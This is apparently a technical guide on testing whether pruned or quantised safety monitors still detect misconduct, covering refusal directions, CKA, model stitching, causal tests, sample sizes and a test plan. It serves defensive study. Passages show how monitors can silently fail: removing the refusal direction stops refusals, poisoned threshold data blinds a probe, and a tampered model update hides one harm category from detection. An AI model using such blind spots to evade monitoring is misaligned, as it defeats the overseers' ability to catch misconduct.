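Prosvirnin and colleagues' July 2026 protocol compares danger recognition across quantisation levels by counting the danger-related words that each version of a model seems ready to use, so it needs no trained probe. To work out how to convert activations into words, a program runs 100 ordinary texts through each version and measures how small changes at each layer affect the final layer on average. Because the program recalculates the conversion for each version, a change in the activations' coordinates alone should not lower the count.

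The protocol also counts words associated with compliance and combines the two results:

safety headroom = safety AUROC − (compliance AUROC − 0.5)

In Qwen3-4B, 4-bit quantisation lowered the safety AUROC by only 0.004 but raised the compliance AUROC by 0.048, so headroom fell by 0.052. Even so, the share of harmful answers stayed the same. The safety AUROC is more relevant for a monitor.

Prosvirnin and colleagues describe these measures as correlational and say that passing does not certify a model as safe. A model that passes can go on to behavioural tests. They found no universal pass mark and recommend setting a pass mark by comparison with an approved reference model.

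### The angle between directions

A developer can calculate the refusal direction, r (the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts), in the original and compressed models and compare the two using cosine similarity. Chhabra and Khalili did this for two Llama chat models. The similarity was at least 0.99 after quantisation, but between 0.34 and 0.90 after they pruned half the weights. The table compares the pruned versions with the originals. "Magnitude" pruning removes the weights closest to zero, and the text in brackets is the sample text used with Wanda.

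| Version | Cosine similarity to original | Harmful requests answered | Answered with an adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, full | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda (harmful requests and refusals) | 0.351 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda (ordinary instructions) | 0.539 | 17% | 24% |
| Magnitude | 0.337 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, full | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda (harmful requests and refusals) | 0.732 | 1% | 4% |
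| Wanda (ordinary instructions) | 0.902 | 4% | 13% |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that a change in the refusal direction is associated with a loss of safety, but their individual results don't fit this well. Two versions of Llama-2 had almost the same cosine similarity to the original direction, 0.351 and 0.337, yet one answered 17% of plain harmful requests and the other 60%. In Llama-3, the version whose direction had moved less was more vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. High similarity doesn't show that safety was preserved either, since some of Kadadekar's quantised models largely stopped refusing although their refusal directions had barely moved.

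Some of the change may come from how the researchers made the comparison. They used the most effective direction in each version, and in most of the pruned models it came from a different token position or layer than in the full model. The only pruned version where both stayed the same had the highest similarity, 0.902. A fairer test would use the same layer and token position in both models. It also needs a baseline, which the developer can get by splitting the prompts in half and comparing the full model's directions from the two halves. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so directions with a similarity of 0.35 are still clearly related.

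A simple calculation shows how much rotation a probe can tolerate. Suppose harmful prompts score 3 standard deviations above harmless ones on average, and the noise is normal and equal in every direction. If the model's direction rotates by an angle θ, the gap along the old direction becomes

new gap = 3 × cos θ

A rotation of 35 degrees reduces the gap to about 2.5 and lowers AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.96, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of harmful prompts caught falls from 75% to 55%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that similar rotations changed AUC on XSTest by only −0.011 to +0.027. These small changes do not rule out a larger loss at the low false positive rates that operators need.

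The angle also doesn't measure how far a prompt moves the activations. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, studied systems that compress the prompt into a short set of vectors and leave the answering model unchanged. The refusal direction learned from ordinary prompts was therefore still the right one, but Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 63% to 11%. The compressed prompts no longer moved its activations towards refusal. Developers should measure how far harmful prompts move activations along a direction, as well as the angle.

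### Similarity of the whole activation space

Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, compares two layers without any labels. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing separately trained networks. The developer runs the same n inputs through both models and records the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's average from its entries,

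linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product, taken over inputs, of a column of Y and a column of X. The bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1 and does not change when either activation space is rotated or uniformly rescaled. The two layers can also have different widths. These properties make CKA convenient for compressed models, but it can completely miss the loss of a safety feature.

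Suppose a model has two independent features. One has a variance of 100 and reflects the topic of the text. The other has a variance of 1 and signals misconduct. Pruning deletes the misconduct feature and leaves the topic feature untouched. Leaving out factors of n, which cancel,

‖YᵀX‖² = 100² = 10,000

‖XᵀX‖ = √(100² + 1²) = 100.005

‖YᵀY‖ = 100

linear CKA = 10,000 / (100.005 × 100) = 0.99995

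The pruned model has lost the misconduct feature, which the monitor relies on, yet its CKA score is almost perfect. If pruning had deleted the topic feature instead, the score would have been 0.01.

This happens because CKA weights each direction by how much of the variance it explains, as Kornblith and colleagues show. Rescaling every feature to the same variance would not solve the problem in a large model, because deleting one of 4,096 independent features would still give a CKA score of √(4,095/4,096), or 0.9999.

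Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness when they tested CKA on BERT. They deleted directions from the model's last layer, starting with those along which the activations varied least. They counted a change in CKA as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting weights. The change did not pass that threshold until they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a probe for positive or negative sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

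Another measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Ding and colleagues found it more consistent than CKA. It detected the damage after about 85% of the directions were gone, when the probe's accuracy was 70%, which is still late for a safety check.

CKA can also be low when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving some data points, or even a single outlier, far enough in one direction can sharply reduce CKA, even if the next layer ignores that direction. They also altered networks to make CKA high or low with little effect on the networks' behaviour. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can approach zero for two models that compute the same function.

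The results also depend on which version of CKA is used. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that a version that emphasises nearby examples gave noticeably different patterns from linear CKA. A developer can use CKA to look for layers that have changed a great deal, but should not approve a compressed monitor just because its CKA score is high.

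### Joining the two models

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations. The developer runs a transcript through the reduced model's early layers, passes the activations to the full model's later layers and checks whether the verdict stays the same. If the models use different coordinates, a small learned map translates between them.

Suppose both models have 32 layers, and the developer joins the reduced model's first 20 to the full model's last 12. If the stitched model still catches the bad transcripts, the reduced model's early layers provide the information the full model's later layers need. The developer can also join the full model's early layers to the reduced model's later ones. If that combination fails, the reduced model's later layers may no longer be able to use the information.

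Joining the models near the start is a weak test, because the full model's remaining layers can redo most of the processing. After layer 2, for example, the activations may still mostly represent individual words, and the full model has 30 layers left in which to compute their meaning. The developer should therefore join the models at several depths.

The learned map can also distort the result. A map trained on examples of misconduct might learn to detect misconduct on its own, so it is safer to train the map to match activations on ordinary text. But a map trained that way may miss small features, for much the same reason that CKA does. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, a map that dropped the misconduct feature would still explain 99% of the variance. As a control, the developer can join the full model to itself through a map trained in the same way. If that also fails, the problem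 is in the map. When pruning has left the vector width unchanged, it is worth trying the join without a map first.

### Changing the representation

Causal tests change the activations directly and measure the effect on the reduced model's behaviour. To remove a direction, a program subtracts the part of each activation vector that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is the direction r rescaled to length 1. If x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (0, 1), removing the direction gives (3, 0). To add the direction, the program replaces x with x + r. If refusal depends on the direction, removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

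Chhabra and Khalili found both effects in the compressed models, even in versions where the direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.34 to the original. Someone who checked only the angle might have concluded that the mechanism was gone. However, the tests used only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, and the researchers chose each direction by how well it worked on those same prompts, so the results may somewhat overstate the effects.

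They also strengthened the original model's refusal direction in one layer of each pruned model. This reduced the success rate of suffix attacks by up to 41% in relative terms, but made no difference in one version of Llama-3. At least some of the pruned models could therefore still use the original direction.

Causal tests can also show whether a mechanism is broken or only missing the signal that triggers it. When Nguyen and Lin added a refusal signal to the compressed prompts, refusals returned to nearly their normal rate. The model could still refuse, but the compressed prompts had stopped triggering refusals.

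For a monitor, the outcome to measure is the suspicion score. The developer can write pairs of transcripts that differ in one fact, such as whether the agent had permission to copy a file, and copy one component's activations from the bad transcript into the harmless one. Then

share of the effect transferred = (score after copying − harmless score) / (bad score − harmless score)

If the full monitor gives the harmless transcript a 2, the bad one an 8 and the altered run a 6.5, the component transfers 4.5 of the 6 points, or 75% of the effect. If the same component transfers only 10% in the pruned monitor, pruning has changed how the monitor reaches its verdict. The verdict may still be right if another component has taken over.

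Elluru and colleagues used copied activations to compare a model's most important components before and after compression. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the overlap between the two top-25 lists (components in both lists divided by components in either) was 0.76 after pruning and 0.80 after quantisation. For the 25 least important components, the overlap was 0.44 after pruning and 0.12 after quantisation. The questions were about the colours and sizes of objects, so safety-related components might behave differently.

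Copying or removing activations can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the feature under test, so the developer should repeat each test with a random direction of the same length and check that the model still writes coherent replies. Intervening only at layers where a probe works well may miss other layers that affect behaviour. Prosvirnin and colleagues report that restoring the original weights in a few layers of a 4-bit model noticeably changed its behaviour, although they had not chosen those layers for their recognition scores.

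### How many cases a test needs

If a monitor misses a share p of bad cases, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A monitor that misses none of 300 cases could still miss up to about 1% of cases in general. That limit rises to about 1.6% if it misses one of the 300, and to about 2.6% if it misses three.

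A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a check is reliable. Kadadekar's screening rule identified all ten of the quantised models with a dangerous loss of refusals, but the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate extended down to 72%, so the rule could miss more than a quarter of such models.

The limit applies only to cases like those tested. If the 300 cases are split equally among six kinds of misconduct, a monitor that catches all 50 cases of one kind could still have a miss rate of up to 5.8% for that kind. Cases must also be independent. Ten rewrites of each of 30 requests provide less evidence than 300 separate requests, because a monitor that misses one version will probably miss others.

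Testing many kinds of cases separately also makes it more likely that a monitor will pass at least one test by chance. If its miss rate were exactly at the allowed limit on eight kinds, it would have a 5% chance of a perfect score on each and a 34% chance on at least one. To show with 99% confidence that the miss rate for each kind is below 1%, a developer needs about 460 cases of that kind without a miss.

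### A test plan for one pruned monitor

Suppose a developer has a monitor with 8 billion weights that gives each agent transcript a suspicion score. The monitor is the first stage of a cascade, and its threshold flags 1% of harmless sessions. The developer removes half of the monitor's weights and wants to know whether the pruned version can replace the original.

1. **Choose the limits before seeing any results.** For example, the pruned monitor may lose at most 3% of the full monitor's catches for any kind of misconduct, and it must flag fewer than 1.5% of harmless test sessions.
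2. **Collect the test data.** The developer gathers 300 independent bad transcripts for each of six known kinds of misconduct, such as data theft and tampering with tests, and 10,000 harmless transcripts from ordinary traffic. The sample text for pruning and the training examples for probes must come from other transcripts.
3. **Set aside unseen kinds of harm.** Two more kinds, such as hidden backdoors and deliberately wrong answers, also get 300 transcripts each. The developer keeps all examples of these kinds out of pruning and probe training.
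4. **Set a new threshold.** The developer chooses it on 5,000 of the harmless transcripts and counts false alarms on the other 5,000. About 50 are expected, and 75 or more means failure.
5. **Compare verdicts case by case.** If the full monitor caught 270 of 300 cases of data theft, the pruned one can lose up to three of them. With three losses, the highest plausible loss rate is about 2.9%, and with four it exceeds the limit.
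6. **Repeat the comparison on the unseen kinds.** The developer should also report the total share caught, because the full monitor may do badly on them too. A pruned monitor that keeps all of 30 catches out of 300 is still a poor monitor.
7. **Apply the old probes and train new ones.** The developer does this at several layers and for each kind of misconduct, with arbitrary labels and a text-only classifier as controls.
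8. **Run causal tests.** Using matched pairs of transcripts, the developer copies and removes activations in both versions and checks whether the suspicion score responds in the same way.
9. **Locate any damage.** If the pruned monitor fails, angles, CKA and stitching can help find the layers responsible. A good result on these measures does not overrule a failure in the earlier steps.

If the developer uses the monitor's failure on hidden backdoors to improve it, backdoors are no longer an unseen kind of problem, so the next test needs a new kind.

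The developer should repeat the tests after every update to the monitor or to the model it monitors. A new version of the monitored model may write differently or misbehave in new ways, so the tests also need fresh transcripts from that version. Even a small update can make probes perform worse. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples lowered the performance of ordinary probes by 8.1 points.

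The stored test data also needs protection. Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 harmless prompts with harmful ones that scored highly, then used the set to choose a new threshold, which caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A threshold set to flag 1% of the prompts depends on the ten highest scores, so the ten planted prompts were enough to raise it far too high.

Checking only AUROC and the false positive rate can also miss a loss of detection in one category of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled a model update and tried to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack reduced detection in three of five runs without triggering either check. A test on labelled harmful prompts from every category exposed the attack each time, so the developer should rerun that test after every update, even when the overall scores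 look unchanged.
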